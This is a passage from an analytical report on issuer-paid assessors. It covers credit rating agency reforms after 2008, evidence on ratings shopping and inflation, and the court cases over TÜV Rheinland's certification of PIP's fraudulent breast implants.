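Few of the reforms after 2008 changed who pays for ratings, and issuers in America and Europe kept paying for them. Most of the new rules aimed to make ratings shopping harder or to let outsiders check an agency's work. Legislators also tried to reduce the number of regulations that depend on ratings, because those regulations gave investors their own reasons to want generous ratings.

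### Preliminary reviews

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, tried to end the free previews that let banks compare agencies before hiring one. He agreed not to pursue his investigation of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and in return they promised to charge for preliminary reviews whether or not the bank hired them.

The arrangement resembles the advance fee that Bolton and colleagues recommend. A strict agency would earn something even from a deal it did not win. But banks did not have to consult a strict agency at all. Lucas, who has worked at Moody's and as a CDO analyst at the bank UBS, says that banks don't commission reviews from agencies they know to be conservative.

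Compulsory disclosure might have reduced ratings shopping. The New York agreement committed the three agencies to report which deals they had reviewed. In October 2009 the SEC went further and proposed that issuers disclose any preliminary ratings they had obtained and not used, but it never adopted the proposal. American agencies must publish an explanatory form with each rating they issue, but the form does not cover opinions that a bank received privately from another agency. SEC examiners reported in January 2020 that some agencies had failed to publish the form.

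### Opening deal data to rival agencies

The SEC designed Rule 17g-5 to expose inflated ratings by letting other agencies rate the same deal. The 2007 version required only that an issuer-paid agency disclose the conflict of interest and have a policy for managing it. In December 2009 the SEC added a stronger requirement for structured finance. When a bank gives information to an agency it has hired, it must at the same time post all of that information on a password-protected website that every other registered agency can read.

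The SEC hoped that agencies the bank had not hired would publish unsolicited ratings. These ratings would embarrass an agency that had given way to its client. They would also help an agency resist pressure, because it could tell the bank that a rival might well contradict a generous rating.

No agency appears to have published an unsolicited rating since Rule 17g-5 took effect in 2010. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (2025) says that these three trade associations, which represent property lenders, mortgage banks and securities firms, know of no such rating and of no investor who asked for one. Their members bear the cost of posting the data and want the SEC to abolish the requirement, so they have reason to call it useless. But Lucas, who has retired from the industry, also thinks the number of unsolicited ratings is most likely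 zero.

Agencies have little incentive to issue unsolicited ratings, because they take as much work as any other rating and nobody pays for them. The rule also requires an agency that looks at the data for ten or more securities in a year to promise to rate at least a tenth of them and keep those ratings up to date.

The rule may still have done some good. A Fitch executive quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* said that agencies now know they are all getting the same information, which makes it harder for a bank to give one of them a more favorable picture. According to Private Banker International, the SEC's 2013 annual report noted that agencies had begun to publish unsolicited commentary on ratings, which is cheaper than a full rating. CREFC, MBA and SIFMA complain that having to write up and post each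 conversation stops bankers from talking freely with analysts and slows feedback on deal terms. The delay is arguably a benefit, given how banks used that feedback before 2008.

The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) exempts agencies from having to require data-sharing for structured products that foreign issuers sell only outside the United States.

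### The board that Congress did not create

In 2010 Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, proposed that a board under the SEC, rather than the issuer, choose the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still pay for that rating, and could buy more from agencies it chose itself. The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35. House and Senate negotiators then reduced it to a study, which became section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform law of that year.

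On paper, the law still required more than a study. The text in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title gave the SEC 24 months to report to Congress, after which the SEC "shall" set up an assignment system by rule. But the same sentence adds "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", and it sets no deadline for the rule. *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman, describes the system as mandatory unless the SEC finds that an alternative would serve investors better. The SEC has neither set up the system nor made that finding.

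The SEC's report came out in December 2012, five months late. According to Orrick, another law firm, it compared an assignment system with changes to Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended holding a roundtable. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on 14 May 2013, with a panel on each option, but no assignment rule followed. The idea has kept some support. Four senators from both parties wrote to the SEC about inflated ratings in February 2020, and Rutkowski's *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* forwarded a recommendation from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that the SEC adopt random assignment.

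Some of the doubts about assignment are reasonable. Lucas expects that agencies with guaranteed work and fixed fees would cut costs rather than improve their analysis. The Senate's version partly met this objection by allowing the board to consider an agency's past accuracy. But someone would have had to judge that accuracy, which takes a long time when defaults are rare. The SEC still may not regulate the substance of ratings, and an SEC staff report (2025) states that registration is no "seal of approval" and that users must judge an agency's reliability for themselves. The best evidence on random assignment comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers combined it with central payment.

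### Two ratings in Europe

The EU set rules on rating agencies' conflicts of interest in 2009, put the agencies under a new European supervisor in 2011, and in 2013 required issuers of structured products to obtain and publish at least two ratings. Agencies must also submit their ratings to a public database, except those that investors pay for.

The double-rating rule is weaker than the rule that works in Bolton and colleagues' model, which has only two agencies and requires the issuer to use both. With more agencies, an issuer can still try several and publish the best two. Suppose again that agencies are honest but make independent errors with standard deviation *s*. An issuer that tries three agencies and publishes only the best rating overstates quality by 0.85*s* on average. If it must publish two ratings, the average of the best two overstates quality by 0.42*s*, half as much. Investors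 could use the lower of the two published ratings, which removes the bias if the issuer tried three agencies but leaves 0.30*s* if it tried four.

Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined the interest investors demanded for signs that shopping and catering had changed. They collected data on 12,469 tranches issued in seven European countries between 1998 and 2018, and compared those issued before 2008 with those issued after 2013, leaving out the crisis and the years when the rules were only partly in force. If investors suspect that an issuer has hidden a bad rating, they should demand more interest on a tranche with fewer ratings. If they suspect catering, they should demand more when the agencies agree. The table gives the differences in the interest margin over the benchmark rate, after adjusting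 for the rating, the issuer, the country and other features of the deal.

| Comparison | 1998–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three ratings, compared with one | 19% lower | no significant difference |
| Three ratings, compared with two | 22% lower | 26% lower |
| Agencies agree, compared with disagree | 19% higher | no significant difference |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that investors stopped worrying about catering but still suspect some shopping, mainly where an issuer might have suppressed a third rating. This suspicion persists only for AAA tranches; the number of ratings no longer makes a significant difference for lower-rated ones.

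The result on shopping is firmer than the one on catering. When the researchers matched similar tranches from the two periods as a check, the advantage of a third rating remained, but the penalty for agreement was not significant in either period alone. Investors may have worried little about catering to begin with. The study measures what investors believed, not whether the ratings were accurate, and it cannot separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of what investors learned from the crisis.

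Compliance with the double-rating rule is hard to judge. About a fifth of the tranches issued after 2013 had only one rating in the data, compared with 13% before 2008. Karimov and colleagues point to uneven enforcement by national authorities, and they may be right. But they counted only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, so a tranche with a second rating from a smaller agency such as DBRS would appear to have only one rating.

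The EU also adopted a narrow form of rotation, a rule that a firm must change its assessor after a set period. The European Commission proposed it for issuers generally in 2011, but the final law covers only resecuritisations, which are structured products made from other structured products, as mortgage CDOs were. An agency may rate new resecuritisations with assets from the same originator for four years and must then stop for a time. Few of these products were issued after the crisis, and the EU has largely banned them since 2019, so the rule has produced almost no evidence about whether rotation improves ratings.

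### What happens when the payer changes

The reforms left issuers paying for ratings, so the evidence on other ways of paying comes from elsewhere. S&P began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1974, about four years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to Moody's level, and the increase occurred among bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees or had weaker credit.

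Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change. The comparison shows that S&P became more generous when issuers started paying, though it doesn't by itself show that its earlier ratings were more accurate.

*Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) compares S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, a small American agency that built its business on fees from investors. It calls a company "overrated" if S&P rates it higher than Egan-Jones does. Overrated companies defaulted more often than others with the same S&P rating. Companies that Egan-Jones rated higher than S&P did, however, did not default at a significantly different rate. If the two agencies differed only in their methods, one would expect disagreements in either direction to help predict defaults.

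The overrating was also more common among companies that brought S&P more revenue and among those on the border between investment grade and junk, where a slightly higher rating matters most. To test whether incentives caused the overrating, Badoer and colleagues used mergers and closures of brokerage firms, which left some companies with fewer stock analysts for reasons unrelated to their credit. S&P then became more likely to overrate those companies than similar ones that had lost no analysts. Fewer analysts are less likely to expose an inflated rating, so this is roughly what we would expect from the condition for catering. One of the three researchers, James, had worked for S&P as a paid litigation expert, which if anything makes the finding more credible.

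Investors partly allowed for the inflated ratings by demanding higher yields on overrated companies' bonds. But they could not tell exactly which ratings were inflated, so sound companies with good S&P ratings also had to pay higher yields. Some of these sound companies borrowed instead from banks, which could examine them directly.

An investor-paid agency may also improve the ratings of issuer-paid agencies. Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it, and found that the ratings became more responsive to the company's credit risk. Badoer and colleagues similarly found that S&P tended to move towards Egan-Jones when S&P had started out more optimistic, while Egan-Jones showed no such tendency. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked those that were attracting attention anyway, so its coverage probably doesn't explain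 all of the improvement.

Competition from another issuer-paid agency seems to have had the opposite effect. *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis* (Darcy), citing an early version of a study by Becker and Milbourn, reports that Fitch's market share rose from 10% to about a third in the decade or so after a French group bought it in 1997. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to measure the effect of competition. Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. But Fitch did not expand at random. If it grew fastest in industries whose credit was changing for other reasons, some of the decline in rating quality would have happened without it.

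Congress's 2006 rating law aimed to increase competition by opening official recognition to any agency with three years of experience, 20 customers and ten letters of recommendation. Ten agencies were recognised at the end of 2024. Lucas argues that a newcomer without a reputation has little to offer an issuer except a higher rating. He cites a 2019 Wall Street Journal analysis of about 30,000 ratings, which found that DBRS, Kroll (now KBRA) and Morningstar tended to rate the same bonds higher than the three large agencies did.

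Who pays each agency may explain the contrast between Fitch and Egan-Jones. Fitch, which issuers pay, can take fees from a competing agency, while Egan-Jones, which investors pay, doesn't compete for those fees but can expose a competitor's ratings as too lenient.

Penalties don't appear to have removed the bias. S&P alone paid $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when an agency downgrades the borrower. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a company when doing so would raise its interest costs, especially if it was one of their most profitable clients. The settlements did not prevent this. An honest agency should, if anything, be harsher in such cases, because the higher interest makes default more likely. The banks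 that made these loans charged more to allow for the bias and sold more of the affected loans to other investors, who took less account of it.

### Would investor-paid agencies be any better?

Lucas doubts that ending issuer-pays would make ratings accurate, because S&P kept its ratings of subprime mortgage bonds too high even when generous ratings could no longer win it business in that market. New subprime mortgage securities fell from $509 billion in 2006 to practically nothing after 2007. In April 2008, UBS analysts expected 292 of 400 widely followed subprime bonds to lose some of their principal, but S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted. Lucas does not test any investor-paid ratings.

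Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had lost the skill to judge credit after decades of not needing it. His most telling comparison is with Fitch. By December 2007, Fitch had downgraded 815 subprime CDO tranches by an average of 8.4 notches, while S&P had downgraded the same tranches by an average of 1.9. Issuers paid both agencies, so a difference in who paid can't explain the gap.

Skill may not account for all of it. Even with no new fees at stake, steeply downgrading its own recent ratings would have exposed S&P to embarrassment and perhaps to lawsuits. Lucas argues persuasively that banks would not have punished S&P by taking other business away, since they had turned pessimistic about subprime themselves, but he says less about an agency's reluctance to admit a mistake. The benchmark also comes from UBS, where he worked at the time, although market prices supported much the same conclusion.

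The Egan-Jones studies cannot show how well an investor-paid agency would have handled CDOs, because Egan-Jones rated companies and is not registered with the SEC to rate asset-backed securities. The studies are fairly good evidence that issuers' money biases corporate ratings, but Lucas gives good reason to doubt that an agency would become competent as soon as issuers stopped paying it.

Lucas proposes that an agency earn no more from issuers than it earns from selling credit research to investors. The agencies currently take in about 20 times as much from ratings as from research, so they would have to expand their research enormously or give up most of their rating business. The free-rider problem applies here too, though less severely, because a detailed analysis is harder to pass around than a three-letter grade. Lucas points out that American firms already employ about 74,000 credit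 analysts, at a cost of about $5 billion a year, which suggests that investors will pay for analysis they trust.

This plan depends on investors wanting accurate ratings, and many have reasons not to want them. Thomas McGuire, the head of ratings at Moody's, told the SEC in 1995 that regulation had turned a rating into "a license from a government". An agency could sell that licence even after investors stopped trusting its ratings.

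### Taking ratings out of regulation

The Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Ratings no longer determine how much capital American banks must hold, and the SEC dropped them from many of its own requirements. Lucas considers this the most promising change, although legislators made it to protect banks, not to improve ratings.

The reform left a large gap in insurance, which is regulated by the states rather than the federal government. State regulators work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which stopped using ratings to set capital for mortgage securities. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) explains that the NAIC still relies on ratings for most other bonds, alongside reviews by its own staff. Insurers need less capital against bonds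 with higher ratings.

### Private ratings and life insurers

Much recent lending to companies comes from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. This private credit often carries a private rating, which the agency shares only with the issuer or particular investors. According to the SEC staff report, small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments, and most come from Egan-Jones and KBRA. The International Monetary Fund counted about 7,000 securities with private ratings from specialised agencies in 2023, up from about 2,000 four years earlier, according to Institutional Investor. The number with private ratings from the three large agencies stayed at about 1,000.

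The best justification for issuer-pays is that everyone can see the rating, an advantage that private ratings lack. Investors sometimes pay for private ratings themselves, but this does not help much, because an insurer that buys a rating to reduce its own capital requirement wants a generous one, just as the issuer does.

In 2021, the NAIC changed its capital rules, raising the capital that many insurers needed for a given portfolio. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the life insurers most exposed to the change moved into privately rated bonds. These had better ratings than other bonds from the same issuer and paid more interest than other bonds with the same rating, which suggests that they were riskier than their ratings indicated. When the researchers accounted for this, much of the apparent improvement in the safety of insurers' portfolios after the reform disappeared.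 Companies with closer ties to the affected insurers also began to issue more private debt.

*Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), by Li, Oh and Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, reports that American life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018, or 1.5% of their bonds, to $481 billion in 2025, or about 12%. Insurers were twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond for losses as a publicly rated one with the same rating, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. The researchers estimate that insurers would need roughly $4 billion to $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings matched the risk.

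KBRA, which has an obvious interest in the matter, published a rebuttal by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, that the study weights all write-downs equally, whatever their size, and that it doesn't identify which agency gave each rating. They also point out that the strongest results come from bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the privately rated total, whereas the capital estimate is based on the assumption that every private rating is two notches too high.

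That last objection is sound and makes the capital estimate rather shaky. Even at face value, $4 billion is only about 0.5% of the industry's capital. But the rebuttal leaves the finding about the riskiest bonds mostly intact, and an industry-wide average is not very reassuring when the largest insurers with the most high-yield debt hold a disproportionate share of the private ratings. KBRA (2026) also reported that its private and public ratings are equally stable, at about 96% on its own measure, but stability is a poor test here because an agency that is slow to downgrade will have very stable ratings.

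Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reached a more mixed conclusion in *Market Knows Best*. They estimate that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth three notches, about the distance from A− to BBB−. However, they attribute a substantial part of this risk to the difficulty of selling the bonds, which credit ratings do not normally measure. That difficulty may not matter to an insurer that can hold a bond to maturity. It cannot explain the Columbia result as easily, because a low market price alone does not oblige an insurer to write a bond down.

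The NAIC's own comparison found widespread inflation in private ratings, but the NAIC later withdrew the report, according to CeFPro's *Private credit risks spark clash between regulators and insurers* (2026). Fitch, which competes with the smaller agencies, has cited the study against them, and KBRA has accused Fitch of misleading the market by relying on it. The Columbia researchers found that when a bond moved from review by the NAIC's staff to a private rating, its grade went up more than four times as often as it went down, Institutional Investor reports. Insurers presumably move a bond when they expect a better rating, so the figure probably exaggerates how much more lenient the agencies are in general, but it is very direct evidence of shopping.

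NAIC staff can now challenge the capital treatment that follows from an agency's rating, a power the SEC lacks. The NAIC recorded in 2026 that the process was ready for use. It also wants to vet the agencies whose ratings it accepts. Insurers and agencies have objected to parts of that plan, and regulators told them they would not act before preparing a revised draft, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan*. Neither measure would stop issuers or insurers from choosing and paying the agency.

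## The PIP breast implants and their certifier

European makers of medical devices also chose and paid their assessors, and most could not sell a product without an assessor's approval. The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certified it. Courts in several countries have considered whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the silicone. Their judgments describe a paid certifier's work in unusual detail, though very little of the evidence concerns money.

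### The route to market

The EU's Medical Devices Directive of 1993 made manufacturers responsible for ensuring that their products met its safety requirements. For riskier devices, a manufacturer also had to hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to certify products before sale. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the notified body reviewed the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for design, production and final inspection. For some products it also reviewed a technical file on the design. If the notified body approved, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on the device and start selling it.

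A manufacturer paid for its own certification and could apply to any notified body in the EU that handled its type of product. Taylor Wessing (2017), another law firm, points out that the CE mark was valid in every member state, wherever the certifier was based. Manufacturers could therefore shop for a lenient certifier, and a country with strict certifiers could not rely on them to keep out a device approved by a lenient one abroad.

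PIP, whose factory was near Toulon, hired TÜV Rheinland in 1997. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by France's supreme court, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system that October and renewed the approval three times. When breast implants moved into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the design of its silicone implant. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate 19 days later. The file named a single filling, a medical gel from the American company NuSil.

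### How PIP hid the gel

By then PIP had been using an unapproved gel for more than a year. French criminal investigators traced the substitution to October 2002.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited about once a year and told PIP in advance. The company counted 13 audits, an average of 11.5 months apart, in arguments that appear in the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment from the same day. The auditors reviewed documents, questioned employees and followed sample batches through the records. They never tested an implant, because TÜV Rheinland saw its job as checking the manufacturer's procedures.

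PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they learned that an audit was coming, and deleted purchases of it from the company's computer records. The production documents they gave the auditors mentioned only NuSil gel. On an announced visit of this kind, auditors mostly test whether the company's own paperwork is consistent.

The fraud came to light because doctors noticed that an abnormal number of implants were rupturing. The French regulator received more and more reports, and PIP gave inconsistent answers about them. Inspectors went to the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained an unapproved gel. The regulator halted sales on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

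About 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries had received PIP implants, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), although FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* gives more than 400,000 in 68 countries. Not all of the implants contained the unapproved gel. A 2012 British report found that PIP implants ruptured twice as often as other brands. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), health officials in several countries said that the implants were not toxic and probably did not raise the risk of breast cancer. But the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

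In December 2013 a criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison. The court also ruled that TÜV Rheinland was one of the victims of his fraud, a finding that became final in 2018. Mas, who died in 2019, denied that the implants were dangerous.

### The gap between gel bought and implants made

PIP's employees concealed the purchases of unapproved gel by deleting them from the records, but they did not invent purchases of NuSil's approved gel to replace them. The records therefore showed that PIP's orders from NuSil had fallen sharply from 2002 and that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. If each implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed about six tonnes of gel that year.

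TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP's factory from 24 to 26 November 2004, eight months after TÜV had certified the implant design. Some of them later told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had examined PIP's purchasing department. Comparing total purchases with total output would have shown that something was wrong, whatever PIP had hidden in the factory.

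TÜV Rheinland's lawyers replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought seven other silicone gels from NuSil and made several types of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the relevant implants needed, and allow for stock and cancelled orders. The lawyers argued that the auditors knew nothing about the gel that gave them a reason to do this.

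That is a fair defence for missing a small shortfall, but a much weaker one when PIP bought no gel from NuSil. PIP could have made a year's implants from stock only if it had bought a year's supply beforehand, and its orders had already been dropping. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence also noted that the auditors could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

### The first judgments

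PIP was bankrupt, and its insurer, Allianz, went to court to cancel its policies. Distributors of the implants brought TÜV Rheinland into that lawsuit, and patients joined them.

The commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in November 2013. It reasoned that notified bodies have a public role and in effect guarantee that a product meets a recognised standard of safety. The court thought TÜV Rheinland's task had been easy, since PIP was allowed to use only one gel. Yet TÜV Rheinland had never made an unannounced visit or examined PIP's accounts closely enough. The court also objected that the auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary, which was not itself a notified body.

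The court awarded nearly 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment while experts assessed their injuries. TÜV Rheinland appealed, but the appeal court refused to suspend the payments during the appeal, so the company paid €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP le certificateur TÜV n'a pas commis de faute*.

In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the judgment. It held that TÜV Rheinland and its subsidiary had met all their obligations as certifiers. In principle the women had to return the money.

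The Toulon court was not bound by that decision. In January 2017 it again found TÜV Rheinland liable, in a new case with more than 20,000 claimants. Taylor Wessing reports that the judges thought the certifier's checks had become worse over the years it worked for PIP.

### What Schmitt requires of a certifier

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. A court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013, and an appeal court agreed, as CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) recounts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required.

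The EU court answered in February 2017 in Schmitt (case C-219/15). It held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the directive's requirements, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law when patients can claim compensation from them.

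Under the ruling, a certifier could benefit from looking less carefully. An auditor who never compares purchases with output may never find evidence of a problem, and so may never have to do more. Much depends on whether evidence includes warning signs that auditors had in front of them but missed.

In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal court's 2015 decision in TÜV Rheinland's favour. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, it did so because the appeal court had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed that its gel purchases bore no relation to the number of implants it sold.

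### Three appeal courts, three answers

In the first half of 2021, three French appeal courts ruled on TÜV Rheinland's conduct and reached different conclusions.

| Appeal court | Was TÜV Rheinland at fault? | Period for which it was liable |
|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 14 January | No | None |
| Aix-en-Provence, 11 February | Yes | April 2001 to March 2010 |
| Paris, 20 May | Yes | September 2006 to April 2010 |

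The Versailles judges decided that TÜV Rheinland had known of nothing to suggest that the implants were defective and had reacted properly to the information it received, so it had no reason to visit unannounced. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) quotes the ruling at length.

The Aix court took a broader view of the certifier's duty. Because breast implants were already suspected of being a health risk, it thought TÜV Rheinland had to check where the raw materials came from, including by examining records of the materials bought and used. In the court's view, these records would have shown the mismatch over several years and led to surprise visits, which would inevitably have exposed the hidden gel. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court accepted claims from 13,456 women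 and rejected 6,205 because their documents didn't prove they had the certified model.

The Paris judges relied on an accumulation of warning signs. The auditors had repeatedly recorded serious faults in PIP's sterilisation and complaint handling, and at one point had been unable to check its complaints database. The court decided that by September 2006 these faults and the gel purchases called for a surprise visit. Women who had received their implants before then got nothing from TÜV Rheinland. Cyprus Mail's *French court victims of PIP breast implant scandal should be compensated* (2021) reports that the case involved 2,700 women. Those who succeeded received first payments of €3,000 or €6,000.

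On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault, but found that the Aix and Paris courts had each contradicted themselves about dates. Aix had made the company liable from April 2001, before the fraud began. Paris had made it liable only from September 2006, despite finding that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004. The Cour de cassation held that records open to the auditors showed the lack of purchases, which could have justified a surprise visit as early as 2004. It corrected the Paris start date only for one distributor, whose appeal had raised the point, and sent the unresolved questions to the appeal court in Lyon.

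A court in Darmstadt dismissed the last of the German claims in September 2023. TÜV Rheinland (2023) counts more than 240 decisions in its favour from 37 German regional and higher regional courts, and reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. French courts have not changed their position. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 in which the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections.

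Courts can reach such different results under one directive because Schmitt left liability to national law and did not define what counts as evidence. On the gel alone, the French supreme court seems to have the better argument, because a certifier that approves an implant based on the gel inside it should notice when the manufacturer stops buying that gel.

### TÜV Rheinland's defence

TÜV Rheinland sees itself as a victim of the fraud, and the criminal courts agreed. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP gave TÜV Rheinland's auditors extensive false documentation and systematically removed every sign of the other gel. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates once the fraud came out and filed a criminal complaint against PIP. It also argues that a private certifier cannot search a factory as the police can.

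TÜV Rheinland's lawyers had good grounds for denying that ruptures should have warned it. Official French figures put the rupture rate of PIP's silicone implants at around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, about average for the industry, and the regulator saw an increase only at the end of 2009. The law did not require anyone to send reports of ruptures to TÜV Rheinland. The company also maintained that none of the faults its own auditors had recorded was critical and that PIP had corrected each one.

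PIP also deceived people who did not depend on its business. In 2003, when PIP was already using the unapproved gel, Australia's medical regulator recorded faults at the company, including holes in a floor. The regulator evidently did not discover the substitution, even though PIP could not switch to another regulator.

### Did the fee influence the auditors?

The best evidence that commercial interests mattered concerns TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary. Its employees carried out or joined every audit and signed nearly all the final reports. The Paris appeal court found that they had played down the faults they recorded and had recommended that PIP keep its certificate. It also found that the subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP since 1997 and had managed the commercial relationship between PIP and the German certifier, even setting the certifier's fee.

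TÜV Rheinland's appeal lists the details behind that finding. Two people had taken part in audits and also handled the financial side of the certification. PIP had received a 31% discount on a training course because one of the auditors attended it. The subsidiary had postponed audits in 2009 and 2010. On 26 March 2010, days after the inspectors' visit, one of its staff is said to have described the fraud to the German office as a departure from the design file, before changing his mind.

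*Prescrire*, an independent French medical journal, concluded from the judgment that the subsidiary had mixed auditing with the management of certification fees (*Dispositifs médicaux*, 2023). That is a fair reading, and the arrangement is a bad one because someone who negotiates a client's fee has a reason to keep the client happy.

However, TÜV Rheinland objected that most of these events happened after 2006, and the clearest missed opportunity, the audit of November 2004, came earlier. The Cour de cassation accepted the growing closeness as part of the case against the subsidiary. It treated the findings about independence as unnecessary to the case against the German certifier, which was at fault for its lack of vigilance whatever its motives. No court identified a threat by PIP to leave, or a decision that an auditor changed to keep PIP's business.

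The incentive may not have been very strong either. TÜV Rheinland is a large company with many clients, so losing one implant manufacturer would hardly have hurt it. The loss might have mattered more to the subsidiary or to the individual auditors who handled the account.

Familiarity could explain the same behaviour. Auditors who have visited a factory for years and seen it repeatedly correct faults may come to trust its managers without thinking about fees. The Toulon court's impression that the checks weakened over time fits that explanation at least as well. The remedy depends on the cause, since rotation would address familiarity, while having someone else appoint and pay the certifier would do more to reduce the fear of losing a client.

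A narrow legal duty and deliberate deception are enough to explain most of what went wrong. TÜV Rheinland did roughly what certifiers believed the directive required, and PIP knew exactly what that was. Payment by manufacturers could still have had an indirect effect. A notified body that made surprise visits and checked every ledger would have been more expensive and less welcome, and manufacturers were free to choose another. Competition for clients could have kept normal audits undemanding across the industry without any auditor doing PIP a favour. This is plausible, but the PIP judgments provide no evidence for it.

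PIP is not known to have shopped among certifiers. It used TÜV Rheinland from 1997 to 2010, and there is no record of another notified body refusing it or of PIP seeking a second opinion. Nothing suggests that PIP expected TÜV Rheinland to be lenient. Its choice of a German company over a French one may look suspicious, but TÜV Rheinland had staff in France. By contrast, the owner of the Brumadinho dam in Brazil changed assessors after one declined to certify the dam.

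The certifier's contract with its client can also limit what the public learns. In 2023 *Prescrire* asked GMED, a French notified body, for the clinical data that had persuaded it to lift its suspension of a contraceptive device. GMED refused, citing its contract with the manufacturer and its duty of secrecy. Patients can see a CE mark, but they learn much less from it than investors learn from a public credit rating, because every approved device has the same mark.

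### Liability as a deterrent

The first payments of €3,000 to the 13,456 women in the Aix case alone would total about €40 million, far more than any plausible certification fee. Final awards could be much larger. In early 2023 the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that rate, the 13,456 claims would cost about €220 million, though the 13 may not be typical.

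The threat of liability was much weaker beforehand. The first judgment came 11 years after PIP began using the unapproved gel, and the French supreme court took almost ten more years to settle fault. The same audit led to liability in France but not in Germany. The directive also required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, which protects patients if a certifier goes bankrupt but shifts part of the cost to insurers. This weakens the deterrent unless insurers charge careless certifiers higher premiums.

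Deterrence also requires assessors to recognise that they are taking a risk. The auditors who overlooked the missing gel apparently did not, so a larger penalty might not have deterred them.

Court rulings can still help by making the duty more specific. Since 2023, certifiers in France have known that a manufacturer's purchases should roughly match its output, and that they may be liable if they miss a discrepancy in records their auditors could have read. This makes it riskier not to check those records. But after the first Toulon judgment, CMS predicted that certifiers would pass on higher insurance premiums and that reviews would become slower and more expensive. By then the European Commission had already told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, so future patients would not have to prove in court that a certifier had reason to make one.

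## European rules for device certifiers after PIP

A manufacturer that disliked unannounced visits could still look for a notified body that rarely made them. The effect of such shopping depended on how much notified bodies differed, which two British publications tested in 2012.

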